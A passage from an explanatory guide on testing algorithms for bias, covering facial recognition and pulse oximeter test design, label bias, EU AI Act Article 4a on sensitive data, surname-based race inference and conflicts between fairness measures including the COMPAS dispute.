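Weighting corrected the mix of searches but left two other differences from police work, one of which is picture quality. The laboratory's photographers retook blurred phone pictures, but police inspectors reported in November 2026 that some users upload blurred images or images with several faces, and that the algorithm is still more likely to wrongly flag people from ethnic minorities (Bot Mutiny, *UK Police Inspectors Warn Retrospective Facial Recognition Risks Wrongful Arrests*, 2026).

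The other difference is that the police database is about a hundred times larger than the test database, so it contains more people who resemble any given face. When no error occurs in n independent trials, the true rate could still be as high as about 3/n. After zero false matches in 3,914 searches, the true rate could therefore be about 1 in 1,300, even if every search were independent. If false matches increase in proportion to the size of the database, as they roughly do while they are rare, the same threshold could produce them in several per cent of real searches. The real database presumably also has a different mix of people from the test's six equal groups, so the gaps between groups could be larger or smaller than those measured.

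The result also applies only to the version tested. According to Biometric Update's *UK facial recognition bias report reveals Home Office using outdated Cognitec software*, police were using version 5.5 when 5.9 was already available, and the maker said later versions had significantly less bias. The Home Office has since bought a different algorithm, and its *Summary* (2025) of that algorithm's test reports settings at which performance does not vary significantly between groups. Police forces may resist such a setting. Wilding and Boffey report in *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology* that forces successfully lobbied to use the biased system after complaining that a more accurate version produced fewer potential suspects.

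### When too few people make a system look fair

The same 401 volunteers also walked past police cameras in London in 2022, and testers have reused the recordings. The National Physical Laboratory's *Accuracy and Equitability Evaluation of Corsight Apollo 4 Live Facial Recognition* (2026) describes a test of a system that compares passers-by with a watchlist. At a threshold that police have used in some deployments, only three volunteers set off a false alert: an Asian man, a Black woman and a Black man. The laboratory rated the system equitable at this threshold because three people are too few to show a statistically significant difference between groups.

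That conclusion is weaker than it sounds, because a test with 60 Black women can show that false alerts are rare but not that they are equally rare for everyone. For a watchlist of 18,000 faces, the laboratory estimates one false alert in about 5,700 passes. Under the biometric testers' rule of 30, measuring that rate for one group would take about 171,000 independent passes by its members. The academic Pete Fussey made a similar objection to the Metropolitan Police's claims about an earlier test, according to Biometric Update's *Police claims on live facial recognition bias not supported by facts*.

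Reusing one test set ensures that differences between two systems' results don't come from different volunteers. But any peculiarity of these 401 people affects every test. If the group includes unusually many or unusually few Black women with close lookalikes in the database, each system tested will get a misleading result.

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has proposed a stricter approach for pulse oximeters, devices that estimate the oxygen in a patient's blood by shining light through the skin, usually at the fingertip. Some are less accurate on dark skin, especially when oxygen is low, and a device that reads too high can lead a doctor to withhold treatment. The 2013 guidance, which is still in force, recommends a study of at least ten people, including at least two with dark skin, or 15% of the group if that is more. This ensures that some people with dark skin are included,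 but two are too few to estimate how accurate the device is for them. Only 25% of the summaries of devices cleared since 2013 mention testing on diverse skin tones, according to Sleep Review's *Few manufacturers test pulse oximeters skin tone bias*.

The FDA's January 2025 draft, *Pulse Oximeters for Medical Purposes*, recommends testing on at least 150 healthy adults. Study staff would match each person's forehead to the Monk Skin Tone scale, a ten-step colour chart, and sort participants into three groups: tones 1–4, 5–7 and 8–10. Each group should make up at least a quarter of the participants, or 38 of 150, and be at least 40% male and 40% female. At least half the darkest group should also fall below a set value on an instrument that measures skin colour, so that a manufacturer can't fill the group with people whose skin is barely dark enough to qualify.

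The participants breathe air with less and less oxygen while staff compare the device's readings with blood samples, collecting at least 3,000 pairs of measurements. The average error should differ between any two skin-tone groups by less than 3.5 percentage points when blood oxygen is between 70% and 85%, and by less than 1.5 points when it is higher. People whose data helped calibrate the device may not take part.

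Under the draft, a manufacturer should show with 95% confidence that the difference between groups is below the limit. A small study will usually fail because its margins of error are wide. Under the police test's criteria, the same study would tend to pass, because small studies rarely find a significant difference. A tester who wants to show that a system treats groups alike should follow the FDA's approach.

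Even with the quotas, the study differs from a hospital ward because healthy volunteers have good circulation, and poor circulation is one of the things that can distort readings in very ill patients. The draft also excludes people with uneven skin tone at the forehead or the sensor, and it recommends extra data for devices meant for children under twelve. It is not binding and is still a draft. Taylor (2026) reports in *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* that the final version is among the agency's second-tier priorities for the fiscal year that began in October 2026.

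### What a larger sample cannot cure

Blood samples give the FDA's testers a reliable right answer. A hiring test has no equivalent, and if the answers it relies on are prejudiced, a larger sample doesn't correct them. In the earlier example in which managers underrated group B, the tool's true positive rate for the group appeared to be 80% but was really 56%. With a hundred times as many applicants, the tester would still measure 80%, and the margin of error of one percentage point would make the wrong figure look more convincing.

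Ceccon, Cornacchia and colleagues (2025), in *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies*, measured how much such labels matter when developers train a model. They altered the training data from seven well-known data sets in two ways. To imitate under-representation, they removed some or all of the disadvantaged group. To imitate label bias, they changed some of that group's favourable outcomes to unfavourable ones, as a prejudiced manager might. They left the test data unchanged so they could measure the effect of each change. The table gives the gap in true positive rates between the advantaged and disadvantaged groups, in percentage points, for four of their eight comparisons.

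| Prediction and groups | Undamaged | Group removed entirely | 20% of favourable labels changed | All favourable labels changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High income, men and women | 8 | 21 | 21 | 55 |
| High income, married and unmarried | 36 | 29 | 43 | 63 |
| Employment, white and other | 5 | 5 | 5 | 9 |
| Disease on chest X-rays, men and women | 1 | 6 | 9 | 48 |

Label bias did by far the most harm. Removing the disadvantaged group usually changed little, and it significantly widened the gap in only two of the eight comparisons.

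Strong proxies made label bias worse. Ceccon and colleagues measured proxy strength by training a second model to predict the protected characteristic from the other variables, and scoring it on a scale where 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect. The income and X-ray data scored above 0.9, so a model could identify members of the disadvantaged group and learn to predict unfavourable outcomes for them. The employment data scored 0.68, and even changing every favourable label in it had no significant effect.

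Ceccon and colleagues also suggest that when labels are slightly biased, it can be better to leave the disadvantaged group out of training, but the evidence for this is weak. Omitting the group narrowed the gap in six of eight comparisons, but in five of those six the change was smaller than its standard deviation.

A test set still needs enough members of each group. The experiments concerned training data, and they worked only because the disadvantaged group was fully present in the test data. The test sets were "unbiased" only in the sense that they were random samples of the original data, so they would have kept any prejudice in its labels. It is therefore worth spending part of the budget on better labels. For example, an employer could have two assessors score the same work samples with names removed, then check whether managers' reviews agree with the assessors' scores equally well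 for each group.

### Outcomes known only for the people selected

The right answer is often missing for part of the population. A bank never learns whether the people it turned down would have repaid. Suppose the employer in the worked example finds out who is qualified only by interviewing, and interviews only the people the tool recommends. It interviews 76 people from group B and finds 48 qualified, which is enough to calculate the tool's precision for that group, 63%.

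The true positive rate also depends on x, the number of qualified people among the 124 whom nobody interviewed:

true positive rate = 48 / (48 + x)

The rate could be anywhere from 28%, if all 124 are qualified, to 100%, if x is 0. More years of the same records would not narrow this range, because they would contain no rejected applicants either.

A small random check narrows the possible range considerably. Suppose the employer also interviews 31 of the 124, chosen at random, and finds 3 qualified. That suggests that about 12 of the 124 are qualified and that the true positive rate is 80%. Allowing for chance, the rate is probably between about 60% and 90%. Interviewing a few extra people costs little, but lending at random costs more, so a bank might instead look at how the applicants it refused repaid loans from other lenders. That evidence excludes people whom every lender turned down.

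### Change over time

A test set reflects past applicants. If only the mix of applicants changes, the tester may be able to correct for it by reweighting the test set. For example, if group C grows from 4% to 8% of applicants but its members otherwise stay the same, the old test results for that group still hold.

Weights don't help when the people or their documents change. Once most applicants use a chatbot to write their CVs, a tool that rewards fluent prose may stop favouring native speakers, or may start to favour people who pay for a better chatbot. The tester needs recent CVs to find out which, and should compare the latest few months with the rest before combining them. For outcomes that take a year to appear, such as a performance review, the newest usable records are at least a year old. An employer can calculate selection rates without waiting for outcomes, so it can track them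 every month and investigate if a group's rate suddenly changes.

### Synthetic test data

Synthetic data are artificial records that a program generates to resemble real ones. Testers may turn to them when real records are scarce or confidential, or lack data on the protected characteristic. Synthetic data can also cover rare situations. For instance, a tester can generate CVs with unusual career breaks to see whether the software reads them correctly.

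*Beyond Internal Data* (Ramineni, Rahmani and colleagues, 2025) proposes a way to test a bank's model when the bank has no data on race. The bank's records contain each applicant's savings, occupation and loan outcome. A census table contains occupation and race. For each bank record, a program looks up the applicant's occupation in the census table and assigns a race at random, in the proportions found in that occupation. The tester then runs the bank's model on the completed records and compares its results across racial groups.

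The simplest versions of the method assume that, among people with the same occupation, race and savings are unrelated. Suppose a bank approves only applicants with savings above a certain level, and that 60% of white clerks and 20% of Black clerks reach it. If there are equal numbers of each, 40% of all clerks reach it. The program assigns race without regard to savings, so in the synthetic data 40% of white clerks and 40% of Black clerks get a loan. The impact ratio among clerks is 0.33 in reality but 1 in the synthetic data. The method can detect a gap that arises because groups have different occupations, but it erases a gap within an occupation.

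Ramineni and colleagues tested the method on three public data sets by splitting each into two tables, rejoining them and comparing the result with real records they had held back. Fairness measures on the synthetic data closely matched those on the real data. On a score for how well pairs of variables matched, where 1 is perfect, the rejoined income data reached 0.983. But data generated as if all the variables were independent still scored 0.895, so a high score doesn't necessarily mean that the data captures how the variables are related.

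The choice of linking variable also helped. That example used "relationship", which includes the values "husband" and "wife" and so reveals many people's sex. Occupation is far less informative about race. The two tables also came from the same people, whereas a bank's applicants are not a random sample of the census.

A synthetic data generator can't add knowledge about a group that its source data barely cover. If it produces 20,000 artificial applicants from 40 real ones, the calculated margin of error will be tiny, but the evidence will still come from 40 people. A bank that wants to rely on joined data should first obtain race, occupation and savings for a few hundred real applicants, and check whether the model's approval rates within each occupation match those for the synthetic applicants.

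## Obtaining data on protected characteristics

To compare groups, a tester must know who belongs to each, but the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) prohibits the use of special category data unless an exception applies. Van Bekkum (2025) points out in *Using sensitive data to de-bias AI systems* that four of the six characteristics in the EU's discrimination directives fall into these special categories: disability, religion or belief, racial or ethnic origin, and sexual orientation. Sex and age do not, so an employer can usually compare men with women, or younger with older applicants, using data it already holds.

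The Dutch student finance agency, DUO, used students' type of education, age and distance from their parents' home to pick out those who might be falsely claiming the higher grant for living away from home. Any of these variables could be a proxy for ethnic origin. According to van Bekkum, the auditors had no data on ethnicity and compared other groups instead. Public figures on ethnicity by postcode would probably not have helped, because they describe all residents and not just students with grants.

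The GDPR allows the use of sensitive data with a person's explicit consent. But consent is valid only if people can refuse freely, and a job applicant may reasonably worry that refusing will look bad.

### What Article 4a permits

Article 4a of the EU AI Act, added by the July 2026 amendment, creates a separate exception for bias testing. The European Union applied it from 27 July 2026, well before the duty to examine data for bias takes effect, so that providers could prepare.

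Article 4a(1) is for providers of high-risk systems. They may "exceptionally" process special category data as far as this is strictly necessary to detect and correct the biases that Article 10 requires them to look for. They must still follow the GDPR, and they must meet six further conditions:

1. Other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not do the job effectively.
2. The provider puts technical limits on re-use and protects the data with state-of-the-art security, including pseudonymisation, which replaces names with codes.
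3. Only authorised people with a duty of confidentiality can see the data, and the provider documents their access.
4. The provider does not pass the data to other parties or let them see it.
5. The provider deletes the data once it has corrected the bias or the retention period has ended, whichever comes first.
6. The provider's records explain why it needed the data and why other data would not have been enough.

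The "strictly necessary" requirement also limits the amount of data. In the earlier example, a random sample of 20,500 applicants was enough to measure a small group's true positive rate to within five percentage points. A vendor with 200,000 applications would struggle to justify recording every applicant's ethnic origin for the same purpose.

The deletion rule makes repeated testing harder. If a vendor corrects a gap in March and then deletes the data on applicants' ethnic origin, it can keep the totals for each group but needs new data to test the version it releases in September.

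Article 4a(2) extends the permission, on the same conditions, to deployers of high-risk systems and to providers and deployers of all other AI systems and models. The suspected bias must be of a kind that Article 10 covers. An employer can therefore use the exception to test a CV-screening tool it bought from a vendor. Under the paragraph's last sentence, this extension creates no duty to test.

The GDPR requires a general legal ground for any use of personal data, in addition to the exception for sensitive data. Van Bekkum considers a legal obligation the most plausible ground for providers, since Article 10 of the AI Act obliges them to look for bias. An employer that tests voluntarily would probably have to rely instead on its legitimate interest in preventing discrimination. It would then have to inform people and give them a chance to object. If many objected, the remaining data might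 no longer represent the applicants.

### What changed and who objected

The old Article 10(5), which Article 4a replaced, covered only providers of high-risk systems. As van Bekkum reads it, they could use sensitive data only to look for bias in the data sets used for development, not for bias that arose when a customer used the system in a different setting. In 2023, the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights concluded that the dating app Breeze could and had to adjust its algorithm to prevent discrimination. Dating apps are not on the AI Act's high-risk list, so Article 10(5) would not have let Breeze collect the data it needed, but Article 4a(2) could.

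The European Commission's November 2025 draft of the new article required the processing to be "necessary" rather than "strictly necessary". The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the national data protection authorities, and the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees the EU's own institutions, reviewed the draft in *EDPB-EDPS Joint Opinion 1/2026* (2026). They supported the extension in principle but asked lawmakers to restore strict necessity, limit the permission to the kinds of bias listed in Article 10, give examples, and clarify whether the extension created a duty.

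Lawmakers did all of this, but their only example was tools that score applications for public permits and licences. They did not adopt the authorities' proposal to limit the permission for lower-risk systems to cases where the possible harm is "sufficiently serious". According to the European Commission's *AI Omnibus Q&A session* (2026), law enforcement authorities that develop or use AI could also rely on the proposed article.

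The European Disability Forum (EDF) opposed the change. Its paper *A briefing explaining the AI omnibus deal* agrees that developers must find and correct bias but objects that organisations may now use people's disability data without asking them. Organisations also decide for themselves whether they need the data and whether they have stayed within the limits. EDF adds that the networks of European equality bodies and human rights institutions warned against normalising large-scale collection of sensitive data. More than 80 children's rights, family and mental health organisations and experts asked for children's data to be excluded, but the final text does not exclude it.

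EDF's point about self-assessment is strong. Nobody has to approve the processing in advance, so a data protection authority may see the written reasons only after something has gone wrong. EDF also fears that companies will treat disabled people's data as free raw material for their products. This is less of a concern when a company only uses the data to count errors and then deletes it. But Article 4a covers correcting bias as well as detecting it, and to correct a speech recogniser that works poorly for people with atypical speech, a developer may need to train it on their voices.

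Requiring consent would meet the objection, but the test would then exclude everyone who refused. The test might be least reliable for the people with the most reason to distrust the organisation.

### Whether an outside auditor may see the data

The ban on access by "other parties" could stop a provider from hiring an independent auditor. The AI Act does not define the phrase. Under the GDPR, a "third party" does not include a processor, meaning a company that handles data on another's behalf and on its instructions. If "other parties" has the same meaning, an auditor could work on the provider's premises as a processor, under a duty of confidentiality, although having to follow the provider's instructions would limit the auditor's independence. But the ban also covers data "otherwise accessed" by others, and a strict authority could apply that wording to anyone outside the company.

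It is safer for the auditor to write the test program and for the provider to run it and return only the totals for each group. The auditor can first try the program on invented records with known answers. This shows that the program counts correctly, but not that the provider later runs it on all the real records.

The ban also prevents an employer that has collected applicants' ethnic origin under Article 4a from sending the records to the vendor. The employer can run the comparison itself and send the vendor the selection rates, as long as the groups are large enough that nobody can be identified.

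On Van Bekkum's reading, the ban rules out data-sharing platforms but does not stop a provider from receiving anonymised data from a body that collected it lawfully, such as a national statistics office.

### Five ways to get the data

| Method | Main cost | Whom or what it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Asking people | A survey, a legal ground and people's trust | Those who decline to answer |
| Linking records | Access to another database and a reliable way to match people | Recent arrivals, people who changed their names, groups the records do not distinguish |
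| Using a trusted third party | Contracts, fees and delay | Groups too small for the third party to release figures |
| Combining separate datasets | Little, if public tables exist | Gaps between people who share the linking variable, such as occupation |
| Inferring from name and address | Little, if name tables exist | People whose name or address is typical of another group |

Asking applicants is usually the best way to obtain this data, and for sexual orientation and many disabilities it may be the only practical one. The question should be separate from the application, and applicants should know that recruiters will not see the answer. The answers can still mislead if the people who decline differ from those who reply. In the worked example, the tool recommends 76 of 200 applicants from group B, or 38%. Suppose 120 of them state their group and the tool recommends 54 of these, while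 it recommends 22 of the 80 who decline. The measured selection rate is then 45%. If group A's measured rate stays at 50%, the measured impact ratio is 0.90, while the true ratio is 0.76.

The tester also has to decide what to ask. The EU Court of Justice held in 2017 that ethnic origin depends on several factors, some objective and some subjective, and cannot be determined from a single one. Asking people to describe their own origin respects their identity, but a recruiter who discriminates reacts to the origin that a name or photograph suggests. Self-described and perceived origin can differ, for instance when someone has the surname of their only foreign grandparent.

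Testers can avoid a new survey by linking a system's outputs to existing records of protected characteristics. A hospital might match its triage system's scores to ethnicity in its patient records, and a city might match benefit decisions to a population register. However, the recorded categories may not fit the groups being tested. Several European registers record where people and their parents were born, so the grandchildren of immigrants are counted as part of the majority.

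A trusted third party can link an organisation's records to data on ethnic origin without showing the organisation anyone's origin. A bank, for example, would send a statistics office coded records of its lending decisions. The office would add each person's origin, calculate the approval rate for each group and return a table. Statistics Netherlands later supplied totals by origin for DUO's checks, which showed that DUO had checked students with a non-European migration background disproportionately often. Statistics offices withhold figures for small groups to protect privacy, so this method is weak for intersectional groups, which are often small.

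An organisation that combines separate datasets needs no sensitive data about its own applicants. Ramineni and colleagues note that the problem has no unique solution without further assumptions, because many complete datasets could have produced the same two partial tables. The simplest assumption can hide a gap within an occupation, as in the earlier example of the clerks.

### How inference from names and addresses works

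American testers who can't ask often use Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding (BISG), which estimates the probability that a person belongs to each racial or ethnic group. It starts from the surname, using a census table of how people with each surname describe themselves, and then adjusts for where the person lives. In the form given by *How Proxy Race Distorts Regression-Based Fairness Audits* (2026), Bayes' rule yields:

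P(group | surname, area) = P(group | surname) × P(area | group) / sum of the same product over all groups

Suppose half the people with a certain surname belong to group A and half to group B. The person lives in an area that is home to 0.04% of all members of group A and 0.01% of all members of group B. Residence there is thus four times as likely for a member of group A:

P(A | surname, area) = (0.5 × 0.0004) / (0.5 × 0.0004 + 0.5 × 0.0001) = 0.8

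The probability is 80% for group A and 20% for group B. If group A has ten times as many members nationally, the area has 40 residents from group A for each one from group B. Putting that 40-to-1 ratio into the formula is an easy mistake, and it counts the groups' sizes twice because the surname table already reflects them.

The formula assumes that surname and residence are unrelated among people of the same group, which is not quite true of broad categories. For example, most Americans named Patel or Nguyen count as Asian in the census, but Patels and Nguyens tend to live in different places. A variant called BIFSG also uses first names, and assumes that they too are unrelated to surname and residence within a group.

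Another problem is that about 10% of people have surnames that are missing from the census table, according to *Using Embedding Models to Improve Probabilistic Race Prediction* (2026). Standard BISG uses the national average as a starting point for these people, which contains no information about the individual. The paper instead describes training a language-processing model on the listed surnames and using it to estimate racial probabilities for the missing ones.

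Few other countries have a table of surnames by race, so BISG is mostly an American method. *ℓBISG* (2026) proposes an alternative that needs only lists of names associated with each group. The EU's Court of Justice held in 2022 that data that indirectly reveal a sensitive characteristic can be special category data, so a tester in the EU who infers ethnic origin from names will probably need an exception such as Article 4a.

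### How inference distorts the measured gap

Assigning each person to their most likely group and then comparing selection rates can give badly wrong results, as *Fairness Under Unawareness* (Chen, Kallus and colleagues, 2018) shows. In its example, a hypothetical lender approves everyone in a rich neighbourhood and nobody in a poor one. The rich neighbourhood has 70 people from group A and 30 from group B, and the poor one has the reverse. The lender therefore approves 70% of group A and 30% of group B, a gap of 40 percentage points.

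A tester who knows only the applicants' addresses assigns everyone in the rich neighbourhood to group A and everyone in the poor one to group B. The gap in approval rates then appears to be 100 percentage points, because the tester counts the 30 successful applicants from group B as group A approvals and the 30 unsuccessful applicants from group A as group B rejections.

Chen and colleagues propose using the probabilities as weights instead. Each resident of the rich neighbourhood counts as 0.7 of a person from group A and 0.3 of a person from group B. This gives approval rates of 70% and 30%, which are correct here because the lender treats neighbours alike. The table adds two policies under which it treats them differently. The second policy is also an example in Chen and colleagues' paper, and the third reverses the advantage.

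| Approval rates (rich area, poor area) | True gap | Gap with likeliest group | Gap with weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both groups: 100%, 0% | 40 points | 100 points | 40 points |
| A: 70%, 20%; B: 80%, 30% | 10 points | 46 points | 18 points |
| A: 80%, 30%; B: 70%, 20% | 30 points | 54 points | 22 points |

The last row matters most for a bias test. The lender approves members of group B less often than their neighbours from group A, which could be direct discrimination, and the weighted method hides more than a quarter of the gap. Chen and colleagues derive the size of the error for each group's approval rate in a large sample:

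error = − (average covariance of group membership and approval within an area) / (group's share of all applicants)

The covariance is positive if members of the group do better than their neighbours. For group A in the last row, the covariance is 0.021 and the group's share is 0.5, so the weighted method estimates the group's approval rate at 60.8% instead of 65%, which is 4.2 percentage points too low. The method makes the same kind of assumption as combining separate datasets, and fails in the same way.

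Chen and colleagues inferred race from location alone in real mortgage applications. They found that assigning people to racial groups generally exaggerated the gap between those groups, and that the size of the exaggeration depended heavily on how high a probability they required before assigning someone. The weighted method tended to understate the gap.

Misclassification can also shrink a gap. Suppose a tool selects 50% of group A and 38% of group B, and a fifth of the people assigned to each group belong to the other. If the errors are unrelated to who is selected, the measured rates are 47.6% and 40.4%, and the gap falls from 12 points to about 7. The direction of the error therefore depends on whom the method misclassifies. *STRATA* (2025) reports that BISG misclassified about 15% of Florida voters and often classified members of minorities in affluent neighbourhoods as white. In a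 lending test, counting their approvals as white would make the white approval rate look higher and the minority rate lower.

### Women who take their husband's name

Surnames also mislead when people change them at marriage. Dasanaike (2026), in *Gendered Misclassification from Surname-Based Race Imputation*, used voter records from six southern states, in which more than 38 million people reported their own race. The table shows the share whose race BIFSG classified correctly.

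| Group | Women | Men |
|---|---|---|
| Asian | 55.2% | 64.8% |
| Hispanic | 79.0% | 85.8% |
| Black | 77.8% | 76.0% |
| White | 90.6% | 91.9% |

Women who share the surname of a partner of another race account for about half of the difference between Asian women and Asian men. In North Carolina, Dasanaike could look up women's previous surnames. For Asian women living with a man of another race who shared their new surname, the method was right 13.5% of the time with the new name and 40.1% with the old one. A test for bias against Asian women that used this method would miss many of them, and those it missed would not be a random sample.

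Researchers have developed several corrections. *Statistical Assessments of Representational Reforms* (2026) mentions methods that relax BISG's assumption about names and places, or adjust its predictions to match known totals. BIRDiE, which McCartan and colleagues published in 2025, uses the outcomes to correct the weighted estimate. It allows for a lender treating neighbours from different groups differently, but assumes that surnames are unrelated to the outcome among people of the same group in the same area.

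Dasanaike shows that married surnames violate this assumption. Asian women whose married surname comes from another group vote differently from other Asian women, and BIRDiE nearly doubled the measured gap in party preference between Asian women and men. Using earlier surnames where recorded, and ignoring married surnames otherwise, removed much of the error.

In a hiring test, the assumption can fail for a more basic reason. If a screening tool marks down unfamiliar surnames, two members of the same group can get different results because of their surnames. The correction is then unreliable for a kind of discrimination that an employer would want to find.

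### Rules that forbid asking or require inference

American lending law has long created a need for methods of inferring race. Chen and colleagues note that credit card and car loan companies must show that they do not discriminate by race but may not ask applicants their race as part of the credit decision. The restriction is meant to keep race out of lending decisions, though companies may invite applicants to identify themselves voluntarily, for compliance checks only. Federal rules have long required mortgage lenders, however, to ask applicants their race, so researchers often use mortgage data to check these methods.

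The US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau used BISG to support a case against a major car loan company that ended in a $98 million fine. Critics objected that the method overstated the differences. The calculations by Chen and colleagues show how that can happen, but they do not show that the company treated its customers equally.

In September 2023, Colorado's Division of Insurance went further and published a draft regulation that prescribed a method of inference. Life insurers that used outside consumer data or algorithms would have to estimate applicants' race or ethnicity with BIFSG and compare approval rates and premiums between groups. If approval rates differed by at least five percentage points and the difference was statistically significant, the insurer would have to run further tests on the variables behind it. A common method makes insurers' results easier to compare, but every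 insurer would also be subject to the method's errors, including its poor results for Asian women. An error of a few percentage points could determine whether an insurer reaches the threshold and has to investigate.

New York City, by contrast, tells auditors in its guidance on Local Law 144 not to infer applicants' sex or ethnicity. This keeps guesses out of the published ratios, but it also leaves out everyone who did not disclose their sex or ethnicity.

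### Whether to infer ethnicity at all

Inference gives people an ethnic label they did not choose, usually without their knowledge. Many people find it offensive to have their race guessed from their surname, even when the guess is right. Inference also creates a list that someone could misuse. Europeans have historical reasons to take this risk seriously, since the German occupiers of the Netherlands used population records that included religion to find Jews.

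Supporters of inference reply that discrimination continues whether or not anyone measures it, but nobody has to correct a gap that hasn't been measured. Obermeyer and colleagues could find the bias in the healthcare algorithm only because the hospital's records included race. If a lender has no information on race, neither it nor its customers can tell whether it has a similar problem.

A tester can reduce the harm by using probabilities instead of labels, calculating only group totals, and deleting each person's probabilities afterwards. Nobody in the organisation then needs to see a guess about an individual. These steps protect privacy but don't make the estimate more accurate. For that, the tester needs to compare the inferred gap with the real one in a sample of people who have stated their own group.

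The case for inferring protected characteristics is therefore strongest where the law prevents an organisation from asking about them, as in American car lending, and for a first check on large numbers of past decisions. It is much weaker for an employer that can ask every new applicant a voluntary question. Inference would save that employer a survey, but the answer would be less reliable, and the employer would be guessing about people it could have asked.

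## Choosing a measure of fairness

Once a tester knows or can estimate each person's group, they choose a measure of fairness. The hiring tool in the worked example passes on some measures and fails on others. No redesign will make it pass them all as long as base rates differ between groups and the tool makes mistakes.

### Five measures

Each measure below requires some probability to be the same for every group. "P(recommended given qualified)" means the share of qualified applicants whom the tool recommends.

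| Measure | What must be equal | Group A | Group B | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal selection rates (demographic parity) | P(recommended) | 50% | 38% | Fails |
| Equal true positive rates (equality of opportunity) | P(recommended given qualified) | 80% | 80% | Passes |
| Equal error rates (equalised odds) | The true positive rate and P(recommended given not qualified) | 80% and 20% | 80% and 20% | Passes |
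| Equal precision (predictive parity) | P(qualified given recommended) | 80% | 63% | Fails |
| Calibration | P(qualified given the score), for every score | 80% and 20% | 63% and 10% | Fails |

The last row treats "recommended" and "not recommended" as the tool's only two scores.

Equal selection rates are the only one of the five measures that doesn't depend on who counts as qualified, but they also ignore which members of each group the tool picks. A tool that recommended the best half of group A and a random half of group B would pass. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (Ferrara, 2026) describes a subtler case, in which a model favours a group on one variable and penalises it on another, so the two effects cancel out and the selection rates match.

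When a hiring tool has equal true positive rates across groups, qualified applicants in each group are equally likely to be recommended. This protects the people whom the tool's mistakes harm most. Equal error rates extend the protection to unqualified applicants. Precision matters more to the recruiter, who sees only the recommendation and needs to know how likely a recommended applicant is to be qualified.

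Calibration is most useful for tools that give a range of scores. Suppose a second tool estimates each applicant's chance of being qualified as 90%, 50% or 10%.

| Score | Group A applicants | Of whom qualified | Group B applicants | Of whom qualified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 400 | 360 | 30 | 27 |
| 50% | 200 | 100 | 40 | 20 |
| 10% | 400 | 40 | 130 | 13 |
| All | 1,000 | 500 | 200 | 60 |

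This tool is perfectly calibrated, since a score of 90% means a 90% chance in both groups. It can still fail the other four measures. If the employer interviews everyone who scores at least 50%, the selection rates are 60% in one group and 35% in the other, the true positive rates are 92% and 78%, the false positive rates are 28% and 16%, and the precision is 77% and 67%.

### Why the measures conflict

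The conflict follows from an equation in Chouldechova (2017), *Fair prediction with disparate impact*. Let N be the number of people in a group, p the base rate, PPV the precision (positive predictive value), and TPR and FPR the true and false positive rates.

The group has N × p qualified members, and the tool correctly recommends N × p × TPR of them. For every correct recommendation it makes (1 − PPV) / PPV wrong ones. Multiplying the two gives the number of wrong recommendations, and dividing that by the N × (1 − p) unqualified members gives the false positive rate:

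FPR = (p / (1 − p)) × ((1 − PPV) / PPV) × TPR

For group A this is 1 × 0.25 × 0.8 = 0.2. For group B it is 0.43 × 0.58 × 0.8, which is also 0.2.

Suppose two groups have the same true positive rate, false positive rate and precision. Every term except p / (1 − p) is then the same for both groups, so p / (1 − p) must be the same too, which means the groups have the same base rate. If their base rates differ, at least one of the other three quantities must also differ.

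The exceptions are extreme cases. A tool that never recommends an unqualified person has a precision of 100% and a false positive rate of zero in every group, whatever the base rates. A tool that recommends only unqualified people has a precision and a true positive rate of zero in every group.

Fixing one failure in the worked example makes another worse. To reach a precision of 80% for group B while still finding 48 of its 60 qualified applicants, the tool could recommend only 12 unqualified ones instead of 28. Unqualified applicants from group A would then be more than twice as likely to get an interview as those from group B, and the impact ratio would fall from 0.76 to 0.60. To match group A's selection rate instead, the tool would have to recommend 100 people from group B. At most 60 of them could be qualified, so its precision for group B could not exceed 60%.

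In *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016) prove a similar result for scores. They set three conditions: the scores are calibrated in each group, the average score of qualified people is the same in each group, and the average score of unqualified people is also the same in each group. A tool can meet all three only if it predicts perfectly or the base rates are equal.

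The reason is short. In a calibrated group, the scores add up to the number of qualified people. If x is the average score of the unqualified and y that of the qualified, then (1 − p) × x + p × y = p, which rearranges to:

x = (p / (1 − p)) × (1 − y)

Two groups with different base rates can share the same x and y only if prediction is perfect, with y equal to 1 and x equal to 0. The calibrated tool above gives qualified applicants an average score of 76% in group A and 59% in group B. Kleinberg and colleagues stress that the result doesn't depend on the scoring method. A panel of recruiters estimating each applicant's chances would face the same conflict.

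### The COMPAS dispute

Both papers grew out of a public argument about COMPAS, a program that scores criminal defendants from 1 to 10 for their risk of reoffending. In May 2016 the news organisation ProPublica accused it of bias against Black defendants. ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* explains its method. The reporters obtained scores from Broward County, Florida, which used them mainly to decide whom to release before trial. They matched the scores with the defendants' later criminal records, counted a new arrest within two years as reoffending, and treated any score above 4 as "higher risk".

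Unlike being selected for a job, being rated higher risk harms a person. A false positive is a defendant whom the program rated higher risk but the police did not arrest again.

| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Number | 3,696 | 2,454 |
| Arrested again (base rate) | 51% | 39% |
| Rated higher risk, among those not arrested again (false positive rate) | 45% | 23% |
| Rated low risk, among those arrested again | 28% | 48% |
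| Arrested again, among those rated higher risk (precision) | 63% | 59% |

ProPublica based its accusation on the two error rates in the middle of the table. The program's maker, Northpointe, replied that precision was the right measure and that it was about equal for both races. Other researchers defended the program because its scores were calibrated by race. Both sets of figures were right, and both appear in ProPublica's own tables. The error rates describe how the program scored defendants who later reoffended and those who didn't, while precision describes how much a judge could infer from a high score.

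Chouldechova showed that when 51% of Black defendants and 39% of white defendants are arrested again, a tool with similar precision for both groups cannot also have similar false positive and false negative rates for both. If COMPAS had kept precision equal and matched the white false positive rate for Black defendants, it would have rated as low risk about 70% of the Black defendants who were later arrested again, compared with 48% of the white defendants who were.

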